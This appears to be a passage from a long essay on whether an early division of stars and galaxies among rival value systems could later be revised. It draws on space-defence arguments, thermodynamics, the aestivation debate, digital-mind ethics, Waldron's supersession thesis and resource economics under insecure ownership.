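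Lasers give no warning. Wiblin describes a galaxy whose Dyson swarms all fire at one point in the next galaxy with a combined power of 10³⁵ watts, enough on his figures to blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. Such a beam could hit planets and swarms, whose positions are predictable, but would almost always miss habitats that scatter and change course at random. Those habitats use energy somewhat less efficiently than a swarm, so the safest settlement is not the most productive one. An anonymous review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that Millidge's optics are wrong by ten orders of magnitude, though it accepts that his conclusion may still hold. By the ordinary diffraction limit, focusing near-infrared light on an Earth-sized target in Andromeda takes an aperture about two million kilometres across, wider than the Sun. If Millidge understated that requirement,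 the correction favours the defender.

Goodman's *Offensive Dominance in Space* argues that attackers may have the advantage in military space today, given the technology now available to the US Space Force and its rivals. This is weak evidence about conflict between star systems, because distance does not protect satellites near Earth. The evidence for defence dominance is thin too. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also lean towards that view, knew of no standard treatment of the question. They suggest that distance reduces both the motive and the means for war, and compare this with the speculation that South America has had relatively few wars between states because its terrain is so hard to cross.

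The arguments for the attacker mostly show that it could wreck a settlement, but capturing one is harder. MacAskill warns against confusing the two, and points out that nuclear weapons are destructive but still protect weak states from conquest. An authority that wants to give a star to someone else needs the star, and perhaps its inhabitants, intact.

### A lawful claimant meets the same defences

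Dust, distance and the difficulty of braking hinder an authority trying to enforce a new division as much as they hinder an invader. If a holder can defend its star against every rival, it can also keep it from the authority that granted it, however fair the new ruling. Wiblin concludes that whoever first settles a galaxy probably keeps it, so a land grab lasting a few million years largely decides who owns what for the rest of time.

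Young settlements are an exception, because Wiblin stresses that the defender's advantage belongs to a civilisation that has prepared and spread out, and a replicator that has just landed has done neither. But enforcers travelling at the settlers' speed stay the same number of years behind them, whatever the distance. If a settlement takes about three decades to build its swarm, enforcers must leave within about three decades of the settlers to arrive before it is finished, or sooner if later machines build faster than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. If people need centuries to learn that a division was wrong, they will be too late to reach any settlement while it is young.

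An authority would not need to besiege a settled system if its own probes were there from the start. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that a dominant group sends out ahead of everyone else, and that stay unobtrusively in place to prevent unauthorised changes. The authority would then have the defender's advantage, if its machines stayed under its control and kept accepting new orders. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast argues more broadly for early agreement. People will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, the speaker says, so they may want to work out beforehand what should hold for all their descendants. That agreement would include the procedure for revision, which the founders would have to get right while they still knew little about what it would need to correct.

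### What can still change after settlement

Onward expansion is still easier to redirect than systems that are already held. Armstrong and Sandberg note that travel within a galaxy requires much lower speeds than travel between galaxies, which leaves more time to overtake the probes. If copies leave a landing site at 10% of light speed for a star a thousand light-years away, an order sent at light speed less than 9,000 years later will still arrive first. A new holder who gets there first also gains the defender's advantage. But a holder who leaves in secret is harder to stop. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group that wants to escape needs only a few probes, and if they travel fast enough, no one who notices late will ever catch them.

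Trade can change how a holder uses a star without changing who owns it. A holder might use part of its star's output to run another value system's projects in return for designs, discoveries or the results of long calculations, all of which can travel as signals. Wiblin suggests that an attacker who only wants to stop some practice could often get the same result with fewer resources by bargaining. But holders who already have most of what they want have little reason to bargain, and a single exchange of signals with Andromeda takes five million years.

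Ideas can also spread, so a holder who came to accept the reasoning behind a revision order could carry it out without anyone travelling there to enforce it. MacAskill does not count a universe of secure holders as locked in, because people can still deliberate and change their minds while every star keeps the same owner. Persuasion won't work on a holder whose error-corrected instructions rule out any change of mind.

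## Resources that are gone once used

A holder who accepts a revision order can hand over only what is left of their share. How much is left depends on how they have used it, because some uses of a star are almost completely reversible and others are physically impossible to reverse.

### Why some uses are final

Heat flowing from a bucket of hot water to a bucket of cold water can drive a small engine. If someone mixes the two, the lukewarm water holds as much energy as before, but it can no longer drive the engine. Energy is conserved, as Hanson (2014) pointed out in a mailing-list thread titled *for the fermi paradox fans*, so people use up free energy rather than energy itself.

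The second law of thermodynamics makes this loss permanent, because total *entropy*, roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out, never falls. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, applies this law to machines that run on starlight. Heat carries more entropy per joule the colder it is. A machine that gives off heat at 300 K, about room temperature, sends out about 19 times as much entropy per joule as it receives in light from the Sun's surface, at about 5,800 K. It must therefore give off at least about 5% of the energy it receives as heat to remove the incoming entropy, which leaves at most about 95% for work.

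That work normally ends as heat too. According to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), the exceptions are energy that leaves as low-entropy radiation, such as a radio beam, and energy stored as mass. Heat at 300 K could still drive an engine if someone captured it, because space is much colder. But once it escapes into space, it spreads out at the speed of light, and no later holder can collect it.

### A ledger of uses

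The table lists what a holder might do with a star system, roughly from the most reversible use to the least.

| Use | What a later holder would receive | What is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the star alone | The star, slightly older | The light it gave off in the meantime |
| Collecting its light | All its future light, and perhaps working collectors | The same light, though someone has used it |
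| Taking gas off the star and storing it | Nearly all the gas, as fuel or building material | The energy spent on lifting it |
| Turning planets into machines | The same atoms, in machines built for someone else's purposes | The planets as they were, and anything that lived there |
| Converting mass to energy | The leftover mass, if any | The energy, once the holder has used it |
| Radiating waste heat | Nothing usable | All the free energy that went into it |
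| Pushing mass beyond reach | Nothing, unless the later holder is where the mass is going | The mass, and the energy spent on moving it |

Removing gas from a star, known as *star lifting*, is so far only an idea. Most proposals would use magnetic fields to strengthen and steer the thin wind of gas that stars already give off. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface into space takes about 190 billion joules, only 0.03% of the energy the same kilogram of hydrogen yields by fusion. A later holder might gain from star lifting, because a star with half the Sun's mass shines less than a tenth as brightly and lasts several times longer, and the stored gas remains available as fuel.

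How much a planet converted into machines is worth to its next holder depends on that holder's values. A holder that wants to run as many happy minds as possible can melt down the old machines and build its own, unless the old ones already run minds that it would be wrong to switch off. A holder that wants most planets left as they were gains nothing from the transfer, even though all the planet's matter is still there.

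When mass has been converted to energy, how much a later holder has lost depends on what that holder can do with the remains. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses 2026) lists how much of the energy locked up in mass each process releases. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases 0.71%. Letting matter spiral into a black hole releases 5.7% if the hole does not spin and up to 32% if it spins very fast. Waiting for a black hole to evaporate releases all of it, but this takes far longer than the present age of the universe unless the hole is very small. A later holder who relies on hydrogen fusion can get no energy from the leftover helium, but one who can feed a fast-spinning black hole can get nearly as much from it as from fresh hydrogen, because fusion has released only about a fiftieth of what the hole could.

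Mass beyond reach includes probes on their way to other galaxies, gas that has escaped from a galaxy, and galaxies that cosmic expansion carries away. Replacing these losses with mass shipped from another share would use up most of that mass on the way, while reassigning a distant star where it is would use up much less. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, imagine a civilisation that travels out at light speed and sends everything it finds back home, converting part of the mass into thrust. They estimate that only 7.7% of the mass within range would arrive, and about a hundredth of that if gas and dark matter cannot power the trip.

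### How fast a star runs down

The Sun fuses about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen every second, according to Gurses. Fusion turns 0.71% of that mass, a little over 4 million tonnes, into energy. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the Sun is so heavy that it radiates away only 0.068% of its mass over its life of about ten billion years. They conclude that starlight is not a major waste for a civilisation that can convert mass to energy by other means.

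A holder who depends on the starlight itself should count years instead of mass. A star that lasts ten billion years uses up

1,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.01%

of its life in a million years, and one part in a hundred million in a century. By comparison, Ord's estimate of the galaxies lost by waiting a million years to launch was 0.02%. The figure differs for other stars. A star of ten solar masses lasts only about 30 million years, so it loses around 3% of its life per million years, while the smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years and lose almost nothing.

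A holder could deliberately use up a star system's fuel much faster. Suppose one burns as much hydrogen in 10,000 years as the Sun burns in ten billion. It would use 1% of this fuel every century and run out 990,000 years before a review held after a million years. In the earlier example of two value systems, suppose the review comes after 5,000 years, with an even chance that people have learned which one is right. If both holders have lived on starlight, practically all of the mistaken holder's half remains, and the right view's expected share is 0.75. If both have burned their fuel at the faster rate, only half of the mistaken holder's resources remain, and the expected share falls to 0.625. Both figures assume that the order arrives and the holder complies.

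Such a holder would have to take the star apart first. Lifting off all the Sun's gas using only its present output would take around 30 million years, but the holder could fuse some of the gas to lift the rest, since each kilogram fused supplies enough energy to lift about 3,000 more. Heat is a tighter limit, because burning the fuel a million times faster gives off as much heat as a million Suns. Radiating that heat at room temperature would require a surface as large as a sphere 1,700 times as wide as Earth's orbit, or more than fifty times as wide as Neptune's. Radiators at 3,000 K could be a hundredth as wide, but most materials melt well below that temperature. Using up a star in thousands of years therefore seems possible, but it would be a vast construction project.

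### Starlight and stockpiles

A holder that only collects starlight cannot take next century's light today, because the star releases it gradually. This is a natural form of the staged release suggested in the supplement to *AI 2040*, though much slower. If a review reassigns the star, the new holder gets all its light from that day on.

It is also hard to store a star's output for later use. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026), a paper on how astronomers might detect computers in the cold outskirts of other planetary systems, puts the limit for chemical storage at about one electronvolt per atom. Earth has about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ atoms, so if a holder made the entire planet into a chemical battery, the Sun's full output would fill it in about 16 hours. After that, the holder would have to use any further energy as it arrived, beam it away or let it go as heat. Antimatter would store far more energy per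 kilogram, but no known method produces it efficiently.

The large stockpiles are natural, chiefly the hydrogen in stars and giant planets. Gravity keeps a star's hydrogen locked up and burning slowly. Star lifting, the removal of gas from a star, ends that protection. A patient holder can store the gas so that it lasts longer than it would have in the star, but a holder can also choose to burn it before the division is reviewed.

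A provisional division could therefore let holders use the light but forbid them to draw on the stock. Civil law has a right of this kind, called *usufruct*, which lets a person live on an estate and take its harvests but requires them to hand over the land intact. The rule would have to allow holders some material for building collectors. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly the mass of the Earth.

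Neighbours could check from a distance whether a holder was keeping to such a rule. Garrett points out that running machines colder does not hide them, because they must still radiate the same power, at longer wavelengths and from a larger surface. A system that gave off much more energy than its star produces would be burning its stock. A holder could hide this by beaming energy away from the observers or dropping its waste heat into a black hole. Neighbours a hundred light-years away would see the burning only after a century, but if the holder burned 1% of its stock per century, nearly all of it would still be left to save.

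### Whether resources gain value by waiting

Asking a holder to leave a stockpile alone would be much easier if the stockpile became more useful with time. Sandberg and colleagues argue that it does, and by an astonishing amount. Their argument starts from *Landauer's limit*, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit of information turns two possible states into one, so entropy has to increase somewhere else. At temperature *T*, this takes an energy of at least

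*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy. At 300 K the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, and at 10 K it is thirty times lower. Today's logic gates use roughly 200,000 times the minimum. Computers can avoid most erasures by working *reversibly*, keeping enough information to run each step backwards, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and to clear memory for new use.

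On this argument, the coldest place to send heat is the sky, which the cosmic microwave background now keeps at 2.7 K. The expansion of space will cool the sky to a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ K in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule would then be enough for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as now. On these figures, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future would power more computation than burning the entire observable universe today. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilisation would claim its territory and then *aestivate*, the summer equivalent of hibernating. They offer this as a possible reason we see no aliens.

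They don't expect anyone to get the full factor. Near the minimum temperature, radiating away the heat from erasing a single bit would take 10¹⁷ years. A more realistic system would run at about 10⁻⁸ K, a temperature the sky will reach in about 270 billion years. That would still be a gain of about 270 million times.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel argue in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the aestivation argument rests on a hidden assumption that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the sky. They think the resource a computer uses up is *negentropy*, the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the temperature of the sky.

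An engine running between two buckets of water at different temperatures can power a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the colder bucket. The machine can run until the buckets reach the same temperature, and the number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the buckets can absorb. Because no heat goes into the sky, waiting for the sky to cool would not let the machine erase more bits. Stars, planets and cold gas are like the buckets, and their temperatures are still very far from equal.

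Bennett and colleagues agree that waiting pays in one situation, when a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has already brought it to a single temperature. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky. For a store of matter with heat capacity *C* at temperature *T*ᵣ, and a sky at temperature *T*, the number of bits it can erase is

*N* = (*C* / *k* ln 2) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)).

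With the store at 30 K and the sky at 3 K, the second bracket is about 6.7. If the civilisation keeps the store insulated until the sky cools to 0.03 K, the bracket rises to about 992, so waiting gives nearly 150 times as many erasures. A civilisation that starts using the store at once and continues as the sky cools gets almost nothing beyond the first 6.7.

The rebuttal seems right about the physics it covers. Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised the argument fairly, and his own paper notes that information could be erased using other stores of order instead of energy. It adds that very large black holes are already far colder than the sky, so a holder near one could release its heat there without waiting for the sky to cool. The critics admit that their model leaves out much of real cosmology, including the limits of insulation and how slowly heat moves in a nearly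 empty universe. Garrett still describes the question as disputed.

### What this means for a holder asked to wait

If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a patient holder has its own reasons to leave its share unused, and it could pause its minds so that they experience no delay. About 150 billion years from now, when neighbouring groups of galaxies lose contact, a joule could power several thousand times as much computation as today, and most of the gain from waiting would still be to come. So the holder would still have nearly all of its stock for as long as an outside order could reach it. This reasoning applies only to holders who care about the total amount of computation and hardly discount the future. A holder who wants something now, or expects someone else to own the share by then, gains nothing by waiting.

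Bennett and colleagues argue that waiting brings no such bonus. A sealed stockpile keeps its value, so its holder loses only time by waiting, but a star shining into empty space wastes negentropy every second. A holder could reasonably refuse to leave everything untouched and offer to live on the starlight instead. The critics' argument does not justify burning the stockpile, either. They describe sending heat into the open sky while the sky is still warm as eating the "seed corn". Their careful civilisation instead puts its entropy into reservoirs it controls, from which it can recover the negentropy later.

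The dispute hardly matters for a review within a million years. In that time the sky cools by only about 0.007%, while a Sun-like star uses up 0.01% of its life, so even if waiting multiplies resources, the gain is smaller than the loss. Moving computers from room temperature to the outskirts of a planetary system, where it is 10 K, immediately cuts Landauer's minimum thirtyfold, whereas the sky would take nearly 60 billion years to cool by the same factor. The authority would have to give holders another reason to wait.

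Waiting also needs supervision. *Hidden universal expansion*, by one of the aestivation paper's authors, concedes that a sleeping civilisation should still have machines gather gas and keep stars from drifting out of their galaxies. The aestivation paper adds that the civilisation would want machines to stop its own members from starting early. It also considers a civilisation that is unsure of its values and must fix its settlement plan before setting out. The paper suggests that if nobody can renegotiate the plan once it is under way, the civilisation should make room for other theories of value from the start.

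## New minds as a reason not to take resources back

A settled star still has most of its fuel, so an authority could physically transfer it to someone else, unlike a star whose holder has already turned the fuel into waste heat. But by then people may live there, or digital minds that need the star's energy to keep running, and none of them took part in the original division. Someone who would readily take a star from its holder might hesitate to cut off its inhabitants.

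The argument for leaving such a star alone has three premises:

1. The minds living on the share have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake.
2. Cutting off the energy they live on would wrong them, because they have done nothing to forfeit it.
3. The more of a share's output goes to keeping such minds alive, the less an authority can take without cutting someone off.

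The part of a share that anyone may justly reassign therefore shrinks as the population grows. In the earlier example of two value systems, *r* was the fraction of the mistaken side's half that people could still move. If inhabitants need a fraction *h* of that half, *r* can be at most 1 − *h*. With an even chance of learning which side is right, the right view's expected share is at most 0.725 if inhabitants need a tenth of the mistaken side's half, and at most 0.525 if they need nine-tenths.

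A holder could exploit this by filling its region with minds just before a review.

### How quickly a holder could fill a star

Human populations take generations to grow, but software can be copied as fast as someone can supply the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans do in centuries. Suppose each mind runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. The Sun's output could then power about 2 × 10²⁵ of them. Reaching that number from a single mind takes 84 doublings, so a holder who had already built the computers and needed a week for each doubling could do it in about 19 months, and an authority a hundred light-years away would not find out for a century.

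The copies might also decide the outcome of the review. If every mind had a vote, this one star's copies would outvote ten billion humans by about 2 × 10¹⁵ to one. Shulman and Bostrom think that if humans could duplicate themselves at will, constitutions would change so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most copies. For instance, a person might have to share one vote with all their copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

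One reader found the same weakness in the LessWrong critic's plan to assign space in successive rounds. The critic proposed to fix it by counting all copies of a person as one claimant. The reader also worried that people might multiply in secret, and another reader said that some were already doing so openly with today's tools. The critic thought that forcibly aligning offspring to be loyal could count as violating the universal rights in the *AI 2040* epilogue.

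A ban on forcible alignment would be hard to apply to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no neutral upbringing to compare with. They also suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold protections for humans. A holder could use the same method to create a majority who want the holder to keep the star. Treating clones as one entity would settle how many votes or shares they get, but each clone would still need energy to live.

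### Whether minds created as a tactic count

A holder's motive for creating minds doesn't make them matter less. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, so a holder could use the star to run programs that merely behave like minds and claim that a revision would kill them all. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers, report any crimes and then discard its memories of everything else. Such an inspector could count the programs, but nobody yet has a theory that would let it tell which ones were conscious.

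It is also unclear how many people a million exact copies are. Bostrom and Shulman count two runs of the same program as twice as much experience. But the earlier paper leaves open whether a copy is a new person or the original running in a second place. If it is the original, shutting down all but one copy might kill nobody. Copies that have led separate lives for a century are more plausibly separate people, so the argument protects a holder less if it fills its star with copies at the last minute.

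Minds that use all of a star's energy also prevent other minds from existing. Suppose the rival value system would use the same energy to run just as many minds with better lives. On a *total* view of population ethics, which adds up everyone's well-being, replacing the inhabitants could be an improvement. On a strict *person-affecting* view, morality concerns only people who exist, so the possible replacements have no claim and the inhabitants keep the star. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict view because it gives no reason to protect future generations from climate change. They expect milder versions, which give existing people extra weight, to appeal more widely. Anyone who wants population growth to limit revision needs one of these milder views or a separate rule against killing.

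A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates one individual's unusually strong claim with the combined claims of a large group. Copies filling a star have claims of the second kind. Each copy's objection to losing its own 20 watts is more serious than a claimant's wish for a bigger share, but it covers only those 20 watts, so a small population cannot protect a whole star from being taken back.

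### What old land-takings suggest

The closest parallel on Earth is land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples and where millions of other people now live. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can make an arrangement just even though it began as a wrong. *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron 2004) illustrates this thesis with groups who each have a waterhole on a dry plain. One group forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole out of greed. This is unjust, and the intruders should leave. Then every other waterhole dries up. The intruders now need this one to live, so Waldron argues that justice requires the owners to share it.

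In a harder version, the intruders could have walked to another waterhole if they had stayed at home, so their own wrong has stranded them. Some would say they deserve no water, but Waldron asks about their infant children, who would die on the journey and have taken nothing from anyone. The minds in a deliberately filled star are in the same position as the children. Waldron thinks something similar has happened in New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840. He accepts that Maori may be owed apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but not that the land should simply revert to its original owners.

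This seems to reward anyone who can hold on to stolen land for long enough. Waldron replies that time alone changes nothing, and that while a taking is still unjust, people should stop it and reverse it at once. If they can foresee that the injustice will be superseded, they may have even more reason to act early. But once circumstances have changed, he refuses to deny people what justice now requires just to deter future takings. He compares doing so to hanging an innocent man to deter criminals. By this reasoning, an authority has a strong case for stopping a holder from filling its star with new minds, and a much weaker one for emptying it afterwards.

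The thesis can also support revising the division. In Waldron's simplest example, owners who acquired their waterhole fairly still have to share it when their neighbours' waterholes dry up. A holder with good title might likewise have to share energy with a neighbour whose star is dying.

Several critics question how much the thesis can justify. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, argues that it shows only that unjust takings may become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. A fully populated star might meet them if its minds would die without it, but not if computers elsewhere could run them. In *Supersession*, a later reply to his critics, Waldron says that supersession is a matter of degree. The intruders could therefore get the water they need without an equal say over the waterhole.

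Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, retells the story with three groups of interstellar explorers who crash-land on a small planet, each near just enough resources to support itself. One group takes some of another's resources, and generations later a natural disaster destroys the resources the first group started with. Harrison agrees that the first group's descendants may then keep using what they need to survive. But he thinks their need overrides only the claim to *restitution*, the return of the resources themselves. A claim to *reparation*, which requires the wrongdoer to make up for the harm, is much harder to override, and help from a third party does not cancel it. A holder who filled a star with new minds to defeat a review might therefore still owe something from its other stars.

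Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, cites Waldron's remark that everything depends on which circumstances people take to be morally significant. If settlers decide this by their own theory of justice, indigenous ideas of justice have no influence on the result. Rival value systems would face the same problem when reviewing an early division of resources. A holder who wants as many happy minds as possible will say that the new population is a reason to let it keep the resources, while a claimant who wanted the planets left wild will say that the new population makes the original mistake worse.

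*Against Supersession* (Sanderson 2011) summarises two other arguments of Waldron's, that nobody can know how things would have gone without the injustice and that entitlements fade over time. Both are weaker when a review is planned, because the terms of a provisional division can specify in advance who may claim what, and when. A claimant then needn't reconstruct an alternative history or rely on an ancient entitlement.

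### Whether inhabitants have a right to stay

Inhabitants who could survive elsewhere may still have a claim to remain. The political philosopher Anna Stilz told the Carnegie Council that people have *occupancy rights* because they have "located life plans", meaning projects, relationships and commitments that are fundamental to their lives and tied to a particular place. She came to this view by thinking about people who were removed from their homes. Santi Amantini argues that such rights make it wrong to forcibly displace anyone, indigenous or not, although losing ancestral land can harm indigenous people more because of its place in their life plans.

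On this account, a mind created a week before the review would have some claim to stay, but it would have had little time to build a life around the star. Copying complicates this, because a new copy may remember living there for a thousand years and have all the original's plans.

Digital minds may also depend less on place. If their homes, friends and work are simulated, someone could move the whole society to computers around another star, and their plans might continue undisturbed. Heyward (2020) proposes extending Stilz's theory with a right against "nonspatial removal", which would protect people who stay where they are but lose what their plans depend on. Cutting the power to a simulated city would violate that right.

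*Occupancy rights* (2020) objects that Stilz's definition mainly protects settlers and peoples with predictable patterns of movement. In space, that definition would favour holders who fill their stars over those who leave them wild or keep travelling.

### Ways to keep an inhabited share open

An authority could limit how many minds a holder may create before a review. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, society would restrict births, perhaps with a quota of permits, to keep the welfare system from going bankrupt. If the limit applied only in the last century before a review, the holder could fill its star with minds before then. A permanent limit of half the star's capacity would keep half the output free, but half the minds the star could support would never exist. A holder whose only aim is to create happy minds would in effect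 lose half its share from the first day.

Alternatively, the division could let a holder create as many minds as it can provide for in advance. Shulman and Bostrom mention a bond that parents would post before having a child, large enough to meet the child's needs. For a digital mind, the bond could be a store of fuel. Running on 20 watts for a billion years takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ joules, which a tonne of hydrogen yields by fusion. If the hydrogen comes from the revisable part of the holder's share, every new mind puts another tonne beyond the authority's reach, and the holder can still defeat the review by creating minds. To prevent this, the division could make a tenth of each share permanent and require all bonds to come from that tenth. Minds that copied themselves would have to split their own fuel with the copies.

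Some holders would break this rule and create minds without a bond. Those minds would be as innocent as Waldron's infants, and the authority would have to either support them or let them die for their creator's offence. A duty to endow new minds therefore works only if someone can prevent the copying.

Pausing the inhabitants would free nearly all their energy without destroying them. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the states of today's most advanced AIs so that later generations could revive them, and a star's inhabitants could be stored the same way. At 10¹⁵ bits per mind and the storage density used earlier for probe instructions, the records of all 2 × 10²⁵ minds would weigh no more than an asteroid about 30 kilometres wide. But a paused mind can't protest, and a later holder might never restart it. The authority could also run everyone at half speed, which would free roughly half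 the power, but the inhabitants would experience only half as much each year.

Moving minds to other computers keeps them running. Bostrom and Shulman think this can count as survival and need not be objectionable if the minds consent, but many might refuse. Running them elsewhere also takes energy, so the authority frees one share of resources by using up part of another.

The mildest remedy gives a new holder control of the star and any surplus output, while the inhabitants keep what they need to live. When there are few inhabitants, the new holder may give up very little. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that if humans kept 0.01% of all resources and the rest went to digital minds that get far more well-being from them, humans might still do over 90% as well as if they had everything, because total wealth would be enormous. But if the previous holder deliberately filled the star with as many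 inhabitants as it can support, there is no surplus. The authority could guarantee the inhabitants a fixed total amount of energy, but if they kept copying themselves, each one's share would eventually be too small to live on. The guarantee therefore works only with a limit on new minds or a duty to endow them with resources.

Even with enough energy, the inhabitants would live under a holder they never chose, whose values might be the opposite of their own. Leaving their lives as they are would also sometimes be wrong. People may want the revision because they have learned that the minds there are suffering. Those minds may not agree, since a creator can engineer them to approve of a miserable existence, a danger Bostrom and Shulman warn about. If the authority had promised never to interfere with the inhabitants' support, it would be protecting the arrangement that keeps them miserable.

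## How the prospect of revision makes holders hurry

A holder that fears a review can defeat it by using up its star's fuel first, without filling the star with minds. If someone else will probably own the star after the review, the holder has little reason to save fuel for them, even if it doesn't mean to cheat anyone.

Economists use the term *tenure security* for a holder's confidence that it will keep what it holds. A provisional division lowers this confidence by design. The easier it is to take a share back, the less reason its holder has to leave any of the resources in it unused.

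### A model with two periods

Suppose a holder has a stock of fuel *S* and two periods in which to use it, with a review in between. Using an amount *x* in one period is worth √*x* to the holder, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With probability *q*, the review takes whatever is left and pays nothing for it. If the holder uses *x* in the first period, it can expect a total value of

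√*x* + (1 − *q*)√(*S* − *x*).

It does best when the last unit used now is worth as much as the last unit saved, after allowing for the risk of losing the savings. This happens at

*x* = *S* / (1 + (1 − *q*)²).

| Chance of losing the remainder | Used before the review | Left at the review | Average amount the review moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 55% | 45% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
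| 90% | 99% | 1% | 0.9% |

The last column is the chance of loss multiplied by what is left. It peaks at about 11% of the original stock, when *q* is around 40%. Beyond that point, a higher chance of loss means that less is transferred on average, because the holder has already used nearly everything before the review.

Haste also hurts holders that end up keeping their shares. A holder that uses 80% of its fuel in the first period and then keeps the rest gets 5% less value than if it had split the fuel evenly across periods. If it uses 99%, it gets 23% less.

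If the authority pays the holder exactly what any unspent fuel it takes would have been worth to the holder, the holder gets the value of its savings whether or not it loses them. Its choice then no longer depends on *q*, and it goes back to using 50%. If the authority pays only half that value and *q* is 50%, the holder uses 64%. The payment has to depend on how much fuel is left, because a flat payment to every holder that loses its share would leave the figure at 80%.

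How much holders hurry also depends on what they value. If value rises with the logarithm of fuel instead of its square root, a 50% risk raises first-period use only to 67%. If value is proportional to fuel, as it might be for a holder that wants as many happy minds as possible, even a tiny risk is a reason to use everything at once.

The *q* in the model is the holder's own estimate. A holder that is sure its values are right and that the review will be accurate expects to keep its share, so it can take its time. If it doubts either, it will hurry. As a result, the shares with the least fuel left at the review may be those of holders that suspected their values were wrong.

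### Mines, oil wells and forests

The classic theory comes from the economist Ngo Van Long's *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization* (1975), which models a firm that owns a deposit a government might seize at some unknown date. Long found that the threat makes the firm extract faster at first, slow down more steeply afterwards and run out sooner, unless the government seizes the deposit before then. A constant risk of seizure has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If money in the bank earns 5% a year and the chance of seizure is 5% a year, the price of oil has to rise by about 10.5% a year before the oil is worth leaving in the ground.

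That reasoning assumes the firm can extract more whenever it likes. Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, also considered the equipment that extraction requires. A firm that fears seizure wants to pump faster from its existing wells, but it also hesitates to pay for new wells, pumps and pipelines. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. Felling trees takes mostly labour, so they expected insecure ownership to shrink forests.

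To test this, they built an index of ownership security from countries' forms of government and their record of revolutions, purges and other upheavals, weighting each by how it related to investment across the whole economy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 46% more drilling and 25% more oil output relative to reserves. It was also associated with a five-year change in forest cover that was 2.3 percentage points more favorable, about half the average change in their sample of 71 countries. Bohn and Deacon's published version (2000) kept the conclusion that ownership risk sometimes slows the use of resources.

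These are mostly comparisons between countries, which differ in many other ways. When Bohn and Deacon examined 25 oil producers individually, ownership security had a clear effect in only seven. Output was higher when ownership was safer in four of them, but higher when it was riskier in Iran, Iraq and Oman. Merrill and Orlando's *Oil at Risk* (2020) also links political violence in the Middle East and North Africa to faster extraction. The forest estimate halved and lost statistical significance under a method less sensitive to outliers.

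In *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012) call the evidence mixed and offer another explanation for it. In their model, several firms share one pool and some may be expelled, but nobody knows which. The risk of expulsion gives each firm a reason to extract now, but the prospect of having fewer rivals if it survives gives it a reason to leave something in the pool.

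### Fallow fields in Ghana

Some of the best evidence on saving comes from farmers in the Akwapim area of Ghana, who let fields lie fallow to restore the soil for maize and cassava. A paramount chief ultimately controls most of the land, and the leaders of extended families allocate it to their members according to need and influence. For *The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry 2008), researchers interviewed about 240 couples fifteen times each over two years and mapped their plots.

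Farmers almost never lost a field while crops were growing on it, but they often lost fallow ones. Even men who held local office and farmed their own family's land had about a 20% risk of losing a field in each year it lay fallow. For women who held no office and farmed land from other families, the risk was over 40%. Soil scientists recommend six to eight years of fallow, but the median was four. At a yearly risk of 20%, a farmer has a 26% chance of still holding the field after six years, and at 40% the chance is less than 5%.

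Office holders left their land fallow almost two years longer than other members of their own households did. Because office holders might have been richer or better farmers, Goldstein and Udry also compared plots farmed by the same person. Office holders left land from their own family, where their influence protected them, fallow over two years longer than their other plots. In a calculation they call speculative, Goldstein and Udry estimate that short fallows cost Ghana just under 1% of its GDP.

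They also think the system survives because leaders can move land to people who need it, so the region has almost no landless rural class. This provisional division works as insurance, but it reduces the harvests of the people whose land is least secure.

An authority reviewing shares in space would be tempted to reassign whatever looks idle, as the family leaders do, because taking an unused star displaces nobody. Holders who expected this would put every star to some use, including those they would otherwise have saved.

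### Felling trees before the woodpeckers arrive

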